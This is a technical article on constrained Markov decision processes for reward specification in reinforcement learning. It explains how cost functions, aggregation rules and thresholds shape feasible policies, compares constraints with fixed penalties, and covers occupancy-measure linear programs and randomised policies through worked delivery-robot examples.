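# Choosing cost functions and thresholds in constrained Markov decision processes for reward specification

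## What a designer chooses in a constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions in which a decision-maker maximises a reward while keeping one or more costs at or below stated limits. Operations researchers developed the model, and engineers applied it to communication networks. It is now also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. The designer can specify the task and the behaviour to be limited as separate requirements, and let the training algorithm determine how heavily to weigh one against the other.

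OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing software for testing such agents, explains the idea with a self-driving taxi that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If the fares are high enough relative to the fine, the agent learns to drive recklessly. The post describes the constrained version as one where "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

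A collision rate is easier to argue about than a penalty, but the designer still has to define the rate. They must decide whether a scraped mirror counts as much as an injured pedestrian, whether the rate is per trip or per year, and whether the limit applies to the average over many cars or to each car. The algorithm can search for the right penalty only after the designer has made these choices. CMDPs are therefore useful for specifying behaviour to the extent that they remove the difficulty of writing a good reward rather than move it into the choice of costs and limits.

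### States, policies and returns

Without constraints, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, which describes the current situation. For the car, this is its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The agent takes an action $a$, such as braking, and receives a reward $R(s,a)$, a number computed by a rule the designer wrote. The environment then moves to a new state at random, with certain probabilities. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

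A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state, so it may randomise. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, uses a broader definition, under which a policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions and may change over time. Reinforcement learning mostly uses stationary policies, which depend only on the current state and do not change over time. In an ordinary MDP the designer can also ignore randomised policies, because some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other, but this is not true in general when there are constraints.

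Following a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return is the sum of those rewards. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy is then

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\,R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\bigr],$$

where the expectation averages over the randomness in both the environment and the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 at every step contributes 10 at the first step, 9 at the second, 8.1 at the third, and 100 in all. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the research paper behind Safety Gym, list two usual alternatives: a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, and the average reward per step. Under any of the three, an ordinary MDP gives the designer one instrument for shaping what the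 agent ends up doing, and that is $R$.

### Costs, thresholds and feasible policies

A CMDP adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and a threshold $d_k$ for each. A cost function gives a number to each state and action, separate from the reward, that records something the designer wants limited. In the standard form, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out for reinforcement learning, costs add up exactly as rewards do. Replacing $R$ by $C_k$ in the formula above gives the expected total cost $J_{C_k}(\pi)$, and the problem becomes

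$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A policy that meets every constraint is feasible. The constraints remove the infeasible policies, and the reward ranks the rest. No amount of extra reward makes up for exceeding a threshold. A policy also gains nothing by staying far below a threshold rather than just below it. Ray and colleagues think this second property suits safety requirements, which they say generally have a saturation point where lowering the cost further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. That seems right for a minimum distance from a hazard, but less so for a count of injured people, where fewer is always better.

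### Cost function, aggregation rule, threshold

For each constraint, the designer chooses a cost function, an aggregation rule and a threshold. The cost function determines what counts at a single step and how much. The aggregation rule turns the costs of many steps into one number, which in the standard form is their expected discounted sum. The threshold is the largest value of that number that the designer will accept.

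Safety Gym's code specifies a cost function but leaves open the threshold and the constraint function, which aggregates the costs. The software puts simulated robots in cluttered spaces and reports a cost at every step. By default this is an indicator cost, which is 1 if the robot has just done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues treat the constraint function as part of the algorithm and leave the threshold to the human designer. This is realistic, but a designer can end up with an aggregation rule simply because it came with the chosen algorithm. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues limited the expected total cost over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and counted every unsafe interaction as 1, whatever its source. A robot that knocked a fragile vase therefore incurred the same cost as one that entered a dangerous area.

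The aggregation rule is the easiest of the three to overlook. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller for an industrial process with a maximum temperature. The cost is high when the temperature exceeds the maximum and low or zero otherwise, and the constraint keeps the expected total cost under a threshold. The survey points out that this limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not rule out individual violations. A plant operator who takes "maximum temperature" to mean a limit that is never exceeded would misunderstand what the controller guarantees, even if the cost and threshold were both correct.

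A small invented example makes it possible to change one decision at a time. A delivery robot picks one of three routes on each trip:

| Route | Reward per trip | Probability of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.02 |

Each trip is an episode with a single decision, so the return is the reward for that trip, and a policy is three probabilities that add up to 1. Without a constraint, the best policy is always to take the fast route.

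Suppose first that each incident has a cost of 1, the designer aggregates costs by taking the expected number of incidents per trip, and the threshold is 0.05. The robot may then always take the slow route or always take the middle one, which is exactly at the limit, but it may not always take the fast one. It can also mix routes. If it takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips and the slow route on the others, it averages $0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.04$ incidents per trip, which is within the limit. If it splits its trips equally between those two routes, the average is 0.06, which exceeds the limit.

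Lowering the threshold to 0.03 excludes the policy of always taking the middle route. At 0.01 the problem has no solution, because every mixture of the three routes averages at least 0.02 incidents.

Suppose the designer counts repair bills instead of incidents, and an incident costs 20 euros to repair on the fast route and 60 on either of the others. The expected bill per trip is then 2 euros on the fast route, 3 on the middle route and 1.20 on the slow one. A limit of 2.50 euros admits the fast route and excludes the middle route. No limit on the expected bill can admit the middle route and exclude the fast one, as the original threshold of 0.05 did, because the fast route has the lower expected bill.

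Changing the aggregation rule can be just as drastic. With the same cost of 1 per incident and threshold of 0.05, the designer could require the total cost of a trip, rather than its expected value, to stay within the threshold with certainty. Since a trip has either no incident or one, this rule requires that incidents never happen, and even the slow route fails. A less extreme rule would limit the probability of at least one incident during a day of ten trips. If trips are independent, that probability is about 18 per cent on the slow route, 40 per cent on the middle route and 65 per cent on the fast one. A threshold of 0.05 excludes all three, although two of them met the same threshold under the first rule.

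Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the set of feasible policies depends on both the structure and the parameters of the constraint. They catalogue seven common formulations, including limits on the expected total cost, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and the cost at each step. The reward does not affect which policies are feasible, so multiplying all three of the robot's rewards by 100 would leave the set unchanged. The designer still has to specify the rewards, because they determine which of the feasible policies the agent should follow.

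### From network control to specifying behaviour

Kallenberg traces the study of MDPs with additional constraints to chapter 7 of Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook. The chapter covers state-action frequencies, roughly the share of time a process spends in each state with each action. Derman and Veinott soon followed it with *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, which gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear conditions on those frequencies.

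In the standard reference, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Eitan Altman (1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Communication networks were the obvious application. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that newer networks carried voice, video and data together, and each kind of traffic needed its own bounds on delay, loss and throughput. On one type of network, a user could agree a contract that guaranteed such bounds for the length of a session. An engineer there hardly had to choose costs or thresholds, because the network's operators already measured the costs and the engineer could take the thresholds from the contract.

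Reinforcement learning adopted the mathematics without those ready-made answers. Linear programming can solve a CMDP with finitely many states when the designer knows the transition probabilities, but it did not work for neural-network policies for robots. Achiam and colleagues offered an algorithm for that setting in 2017, and remarked that for many applications a reward plus constraints can be more convenient to specify than a reward alone. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing serious harm while it learns by trial and error.

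Ray and colleagues also addressed an objection from researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. These researchers argue that a designer who can write a bad reward can also write a bad cost function, so constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well. They also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse, since a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. Their reply supports keeping rewards and costs separate, but it does not show that people write costs more reliably than rewards.

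Earlier work had mostly used costs to represent dangers. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) argued that constraints could describe any kind of behaviour, and they tested the idea on video game characters. In one task, a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99 per cent of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. Looking away from the marker is not dangerous, so that constraint only expresses how the designer wants the character to act. Roy and colleagues acknowledged that the general framework permits arbitrary cost functions, which may again lead to unforeseen behaviour, and that intuition alone is often a poor guide to thresholds. They therefore allowed only indicator costs, so that a threshold can be read as the desired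 frequency of a behaviour.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) apply the same method of indicator costs and target rates to an algorithm widely used for fine-tuning large language and vision-language models. They tested it on a gridworld (a simple simulated task on a grid), a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task. They note that people fine-tuning large models still commonly set the weights by hand and keep them fixed throughout training.

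## Constraints compared with fixed penalties

The usual alternative to a constraint is a fixed penalty. Before training, the designer chooses a weight $w_k$ for each cost, and the agent maximises its return from the combined reward

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, C_k(s,a).$$

This formula contains no threshold, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. Lagrangian methods, which are widely used for training under constraints, maximise an expression of the same form but adjust the weights during training. They raise a weight while its cost is above the threshold and lower it while the cost is below.

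Suppose the designer of the delivery robot subtracts $w$ from the reward for every incident. The fast route is then worth $10 - 0.10w$ per trip, the middle route $7 - 0.05w$ and the slow route $6 - 0.02w$. The fast route is worth most when $w$ is below 50, and the slow route when $w$ is above 50. At exactly 50 both are worth 5, and the middle route is worth 4.5. A designer who wants at most 0.05 incidents per trip will therefore see the rate drop from 0.10 directly to 0.02 as $w$ passes 50. With a constraint of 0.05 instead of a penalty, the best policy takes the fast route on 37.5 per cent of trips and the slow route on the rest. It averages exactly 0.05 incidents and earns 7.5 per trip.

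### The argument for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using constraints throughout deep learning, wherever a designer has a non-negotiable requirement. They start from the point that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own. It is an exchange rate between cost and reward, so it depends on the scale of both. Multiplying the robot's rewards by 100 does not change the threshold or the feasible policies, but it raises the critical weight from 50 to 5,000.

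Experiments in reinforcement learning show that penalty weights do not carry over from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of eight fixed weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. The largest weight that kept the average return above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight standard tasks, and found that the best weight depended heavily on the task. Even within one task, lowering the permitted cost by the same amount could reduce the return slightly in one range and sharply in another.

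The designer also cannot tell before training what a given weight will do. Ray and colleagues describe this as the lack of an invertible map from the desired safety specification to the correct trade-off parameter. Simple arithmetic gives the critical weight for the delivery robot only because the table lists the reward and incident rate of every route. A designer training a neural network has no such table and must test each guess with a training run.

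Ramirez and colleagues show what the guessing can look like. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most half of its connections to be active. After trying one very small and one large penalty weight, they searched by bisection, each time taking the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) between the closest weights on either side of the target:

| Training run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
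|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The seventh run came within the allowed one percentage point. A constrained method can reach such a target in a single run, and in a timing comparison on a sparsity task, a constrained run took less than 2 per cent longer than one with a fixed penalty. The example shows that finding a suitable weight can take several runs, but it shows no visible harm from a bad weight. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven runs, even when the penalty was far too large.

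With several requirements, the designer must also tune the weights jointly, because each weight competes with the others as well as with the reward. The evidence for this comes from a reinforcement learning experiment in which Roy and colleagues used fixed penalties to try to meet the requirements in their video game task, which concerned the marker, the forbidden terrain and the character's energy. They gave each penalty seven possible weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for 3 million steps on every combination. That took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. They then evaluated each agent over 1,000 episodes.

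With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced agents that looked at the marker often enough, and many of those agents were also good at reaching the goal. Adding the terrain requirement made suitable weights harder to find, because the forbidden terrain often lay in the character's way. Only two of the 49 agents met both requirements and performed well, one with weights of 0.10 and 2.0 and the other with 0.25 and 1.0. Weights that had worked for the marker alone usually failed when combined with a terrain weight. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents both met the requirements and solved the task.

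The grid searches are good evidence that hand-tuning becomes harder as requirements are added, since a fourth requirement would have taken 2,401 runs on the same grid. They are weaker evidence that constraints work better. Grid search is inefficient, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or another search strategy can reduce the work. With only one agent per combination, an unlucky run also can't be distinguished from a bad choice of weights. The constrained agents were tested differently too. They succeeded with one constraint at a time after 3 million steps, but the agents with five constraints had 10 million steps and at first met the constraints without ever learning to reach the goal. They did both only after Roy and colleagues added a further constraint, that the character should reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes. Some of the 343 penalised agents might also have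 improved with longer training or a similar aid.

The last premise is that constraints make developers more accountable than weights do. Lowering a weight relaxes a requirement, but in the project's records it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally. The developers accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy. With a constraint, the permitted gap is an explicit number that others can check and contest, and raising it visibly changes the problem.

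This premise depends more on how people work than on mathematics. A team using penalties can publish a target, tune the weights until the system meets it, and report the result. A team using constraints can keep the threshold and still relax a requirement by changing what counts as a cost. If the taxi company stops counting scraped mirrors as collisions, its cars can drive less carefully and still meet the same permitted collision rate. Constraints make it easier to see when a threshold has been relaxed, which is useful, but an auditor would also need to read the cost function.

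### Problems that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the right weight sometimes does not exist. Their example is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. As $x$ grows, $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises, so the solution is the $x$ at which $\sin x = \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is $x \approx 0.524$, where $\cos x \approx 0.866$.

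With a fixed penalty weight $c$, the problem becomes minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$, the graph of this function is an arch, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. The function equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. A weight below 1 therefore gives $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and breaks the limit. A weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is 0, far below the limit. A weight of exactly 1 makes the two ends equally good, so no weight gives the constrained solution, which lies between them. The Lagrangian method found this solution for the tested limits, but only when the updates to the weight were damped. With plain updates, it oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end.

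The delivery robot's incident rate jumps in the same way. But a policy in a CMDP can randomise between the two extremes, so non-convexity takes a different form.

In another experiment, Ramirez and colleagues compared how precisely a designer must choose a penalty weight and a dual step size, the setting that controls how fast a Lagrangian method changes its weight. They trained a linear classifier on 400 artificial data points and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54 per cent, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75 per cent, with an accuracy of 74 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84 per cent. The other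 five, one of which was zero, were too small for the weight to grow in time.

The score of fifteen to none overstates the difference somewhat. A step size and a penalty weight are different quantities, so there is no reason to try the same values for both. In the successful Lagrangian runs, the weight settled at about 1.83, in the gap between 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a penalty that works. The stronger evidence is that step sizes from about 0.002 to 100 all led to the same answer.

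These experiments used a function of one variable, an image classifier and a linear classifier, and in each case the data stayed the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy affects which states it visits, so every change in a weight also changes the data from which the agent learns. Reports from reinforcement learning are less encouraging about step sizes. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the initial weight and the learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may violate the constraints. Spoor and colleagues compared two rules for updating the weight and found that which one did better depended on the task and the threshold.

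A designer who adopts constraints therefore still has settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues argue that these settings are less harmful, because a poor step size only worsens the solution to the intended problem, whereas a poor penalty weight changes which problem is solved. The distinction holds in reinforcement learning, and it is useful in practice because the designer can detect a failed constrained run by comparing the cost with the threshold.

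### Where fixed penalties are the better choice

Some quantities have no natural threshold. A designer may want a robot to be quieter without knowing what noise level is acceptable, so any threshold would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for such soft preferences and for proxy measures without a clear threshold. A penalty also continues to reward improvement beyond the level that would satisfy a constraint.

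Penalties are also better when the designer already knows the exchange rate between incidents and reward. Suppose the delivery robot's rewards are in euros and every incident costs its owner 30 euros, with no other harm. The right penalty weight is then 30. The fast route earns 7 euros per trip after subtracting the cost of incidents, more than either of the other routes. A limit of 0.05 incidents per trip, even if it worked as intended, would force the robot to mix routes and reduce the owner's average earnings to 6 euros per trip.

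More surprisingly, a fixed penalty can sometimes enforce a strict safety requirement exactly. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, studied systems that must never enter a set of failure states. Consider a car approaching a cliff. Up to a certain point it can still brake, and beyond that point it will go over whatever the driver does. Massiani and colleagues assume that there is some number of steps $T$ within which failure must follow once it has become unavoidable. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward available per step after the point of no return, an agent that passes this point can expect a return of at most

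$$r_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; p\,\gamma^{T},$$

where $p$ is the penalty for failing. The first term is the most it can collect before it fails, and the second is the penalty, discounted as if failure came as late as possible. The designer can push this bound as low as they like by raising $p$. The return of a safe policy does not change, because a safe policy never pays the penalty. Above some finite value of $p$, then, passing the point of no return is never worthwhile. Every optimal policy for the penalised problem is then both safe and optimal for the constrained one, and a still larger penalty does not alter this.

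The conditions are strict: the same action in the same state must always have the same result, rewards must be bounded, and the system must start where it can still avoid failure. The delivery robot does not meet them, because even its slow route has a 2 per cent chance of an incident, so no policy is safe. In continuous time, the assumption about $T$ also rules out Lipschitz dynamics, which control engineers usually assume. Designers often cannot calculate the necessary penalty, and it can be very large if the agent heavily discounts the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, dividing by $\gamma^T$ multiplies the penalty by about 3 if failure takes up to 10 steps and by about 194 if it takes up to 50. Massiani and colleagues caution that very large penalties can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems, so a designer should look for the smallest penalty that works.

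The result also depends on the training objective. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, showed that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, because the optimal policy gives every action at least a small probability. But a large enough penalty comes as close as desired, and above some finite penalty the most likely action in each state is the one the constrained policy would favour.

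The theorem does not cover requirements that allow some failures. *Safe Value Functions* includes a counterexample in which the best constrained policy takes a risky action 10 per cent of the time. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good, so an algorithm could correctly solve the penalised problem and return a policy that always fails. The delivery robot has the same problem at a weight of 50. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit a non-zero risk.

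This complicates the advice to use constraints for everything non-negotiable. A requirement that something never happen is as non-negotiable as possible, yet it is where fixed penalties have the strongest theoretical support and where Lagrangian methods have struggled. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes tests on Safety Gym with a threshold of 0 instead of the 25 used in earlier work. Training became unstable, and the Lagrangian methods could not reach a reasonable reward. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports similar instability at a zero threshold for teams of agents and, in another comparison, very different results with step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had little incentive to make the Lagrangian ones perform as well as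 possible. But there is reason to expect trouble at a zero threshold, because a cost that cannot be negative can never fall below it, so the weight can rise during training but never come down.

### Whether constraints only move the problem

The discussion so far has taken the cost function as given, but the critics whom Ray and colleagues answered were worried about how to write it. Hand-written safety specifications tend to fail because they leave out some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage a harmful one, so much alignment research tries to do without them.

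The critics are right that the same functions $C_k$ appear in a penalised reward and in a constraint, and that training does not correct them in either case. If the taxi's cost function registers collisions with cars but not with cyclists, adjusting the weight will not make the taxi avoid cyclists. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) likewise compares the difficulty of specifying constraints by hand to that of designing rewards. Its example is an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over, which is easy to put into words but hard to write as a function. Roy (2024), whose thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains the grid searches, presents the constrained approach as a method for one family of constraints and says that reward specification has no universal solution.

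Ray and colleagues conjectured that separate "don'ts" are easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. They supported this with the general observation that learning algorithms need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem, and with the example of a cost for striking a human, but not with an experiment. Their benchmark compared algorithms using hand-written costs, and did not involve learning a cost or transferring one to a new task.

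Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing the conjecture. They compared learning a safety requirement from an expert's behaviour as a separate cost function with learning it as a correction to the reward, which amounts to a learned fixed penalty. Their result goes against the conjecture on ease of learning. The upper bound they derived on the number of samples needed is larger for cost functions by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The real difference may be smaller, since they compared only upper bounds, but they cite earlier experiments that point the same way.

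Yue and colleagues proved that a cost function taken to a new environment keeps the agent safe wherever the safety-critical regions of the old and new environments overlap. But changes in the rewards or the dynamics can cancel out a reward correction. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a correction of −60 per incident, which is enough to keep it on the slow route. If it moves to a city where every delivery pays ten times as much, the fast route is worth 94 after the correction and the slow one 58.8, so the robot goes back to the fast route. A limit of 0.05 incidents per trip would still rule out the fast route. Yue and colleagues also report experiments in several environments that agree with the theory.

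Yue and colleagues compared costs with penalties folded into a reward, so their evidence supports only a narrower version of part of the reply. They did not examine whether people describe forbidden behaviour more accurately than desired behaviour. Even a well-learned constraint may not suit a different machine. According to the off-road paper's title, a learned constraint is really a backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. That set depends on how the system moves. A slope that a low, heavy vehicle crosses safely may tip over a tall one, so a constraint learned from the first could let the second drive onto it.

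## What the solutions of a constrained problem look like

Suppose the designer has chosen the costs and thresholds and knows how the environment behaves. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every constraint limits an expected discounted sum, the designer can find the best policy by solving a linear program, which maximises one weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Most peculiarities of CMDPs, including the need to randomise, follow from the form of this program.

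### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The variables of the program are shares of time. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the share of discounted time that it spends in each state and action,

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The starting state comes from a fixed distribution $\mu$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Derman's state-action frequencies are the undiscounted version of the same idea.

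An agent starts in the left state of a world with two states, left and right. On the left it can stay or move right, and once on the right it remains there. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first step carries half of the total weight, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. An agent that stays once and then moves therefore spends 0.5 of its discounted time staying on the left, 0.25 moving and 0.25 on the right.

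The return depends on the policy only through these shares. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post on how constrained problems differ from ordinary ones, derives the identity

$$(1-\gamma)\,J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \nu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

and the same holds for every cost function. If each step on the right earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything, the right-hand side is 0.25 for the agent above, so its return is 0.5. The identity also gives thresholds a plainer meaning. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an indicator cost, a threshold of 5 on the discounted sum allows the behaviour for 5 per cent of discounted time.

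Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent cannot spend time in a state without starting there or arriving from somewhere. Writing $x(s,a)$ for the unknown shares and $P(s \mid s',a')$ for the transition probabilities, the linear program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_k(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_k \quad \text{for each } k,\\
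& (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a') = \sum_a x(s,a) \quad \text{for each } s.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is a conservation law that requires the time spent in each state to equal the share from starting there plus the discounted share from transitions into it. Every $x$ that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of some policy, which we can recover as $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. In states the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action.

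Szepesvári uses the same division to prove that policies with memory have no advantage over memoryless ones. Applied to the occupancy measure of any policy, the division gives a memoryless policy, and the occupancy measures of both policies satisfy the same conservation equations. Once the action probabilities are fixed and $\gamma$ is below 1, those equations have only one solution, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return and costs.

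In the two-state world, the agent that stays once and then moves has to remember whether it has already stayed. Its shares on the left are 0.5 for staying and 0.25 for moving, so the matching memoryless policy stays with probability 2/3 at every step on the left. A third policy with the same occupancy measure tosses a fair coin at the start and, depending on the result, either stays on the left forever or moves right immediately.

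These three policies are equivalent only in their expected discounted sums. The first never spends more than two steps on the left, while the coin-tossing policy stays there throughout in half of all runs. If the designer wants to limit how long the agent may stay on the left in any single run, the theorem does not apply, and a policy with memory may well be better.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

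The delivery robot makes one decision per trip, so its occupancy measure is just the three probabilities of taking the fast, middle and slow routes. The program becomes

$$\max\; 10x_F + 7x_M + 6x_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.10x_F + 0.05x_M + 0.02x_S \le d, \quad x_F + x_M + x_S = 1.$$

For any threshold $d$ between 0.02 and 0.10, the best policy takes the fast route on a share $(d-0.02)/0.08$ of trips and the slow route on the rest, and it earns $5 + 50d$ per trip. At a threshold of 0.04, the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 7. Without randomising, it would have to take the slow route every time and earn 6. At 0.05, mixing the fast and slow routes earns 7.5, while the best single route within the limit, the middle one, earns 7.

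No other mixture does better. At the critical penalty of 50 per incident, the fast and slow routes are worth 5 each and the middle route 4.5, so no mixture averages more than 5. Its reward before the penalty is therefore at most 5 plus 50 times its incident rate, which is 7.5 at a rate of 0.05. The middle route earns half a unit less than this bound per trip, so the best policy never uses it at any threshold, even though it meets the limit of 0.05 exactly and a person choosing one route for the robot would pick it.

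The number 50 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best reward increases with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.04 to 0.05 raises the best reward by $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. Once the threshold passes 0.10, the robot can take the fast route on every trip, so the constraint no longer binds and the multiplier is zero.

Randomising is not always necessary. If the middle route gave a reward of 8 instead of 7, more than the mixture's 7.5, always taking it would be the best policy at a threshold of 0.05. At 0.04 the best policy would still be a mixture, now taking the middle route on two thirds of trips and the slow one on the rest. The best policy mixes routes when the threshold falls between the incident rates of good single routes.

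The linear program also implies that, with $K$ cost limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states, a result Szepesvári credits to Altman's book. When a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed values, where the number of variables above zero is at most the number of constraints. The conservation law supplies one constraint for each state the agent visits, and the cost limits supply $K$ more. Each visited state needs at least one variable above zero, because the agent must do something there, so at most $K$ are left for additional actions. A warehouse robot with a million states and three cost limits could therefore follow fixed rules in all but three states.

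Even a little randomness may be unwelcome. Szepesvári notes that it is hard to get people to accept it in many applications, because a company that chooses at random what each visitor to its website sees will face questions about accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choices reproducible, but they do not explain why the choices should be random. Similarly, at a threshold of 0.05 the delivery robot makes 37.5 per cent of its trips on a route with twice the permitted incident rate, and somebody injured there may not accept an average within the limit as a justification.

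### Why the starting point matters

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best for every distribution of starting states. A constrained problem may have no policy that is best for all of them, even if the designer allows randomised policies. Szepesvári shows this by adding rewards and a constraint to the two-state world. He sets $\gamma = 0$ to keep the arithmetic simple, so only the first step counts. Staying on the left has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, moving from left to right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and being on the right has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which works as a credit. The threshold on the expected cost is 0.

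Without the constraint, an agent on the left should always move. With it, the agents that start on the right build up credit which the others can spend on moving. Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. The expected cost is $\beta(1-p) - (1-\beta)$, and keeping this at or below 0 requires $p \ge (2\beta-1)/\beta$. Since the reward falls as $p$ rises, the best policy uses the smallest $p$ allowed:

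| Starts on the left | Best probability of staying | Expected reward | Best reward without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same rewards, threshold and two possible actions, but the best behaviour on the left ranges from always moving to never moving. The last column shows the reward lost by forbidding randomness. This loss is half the reward whenever more than 50 per cent of starts, but not all of them, are on the left.

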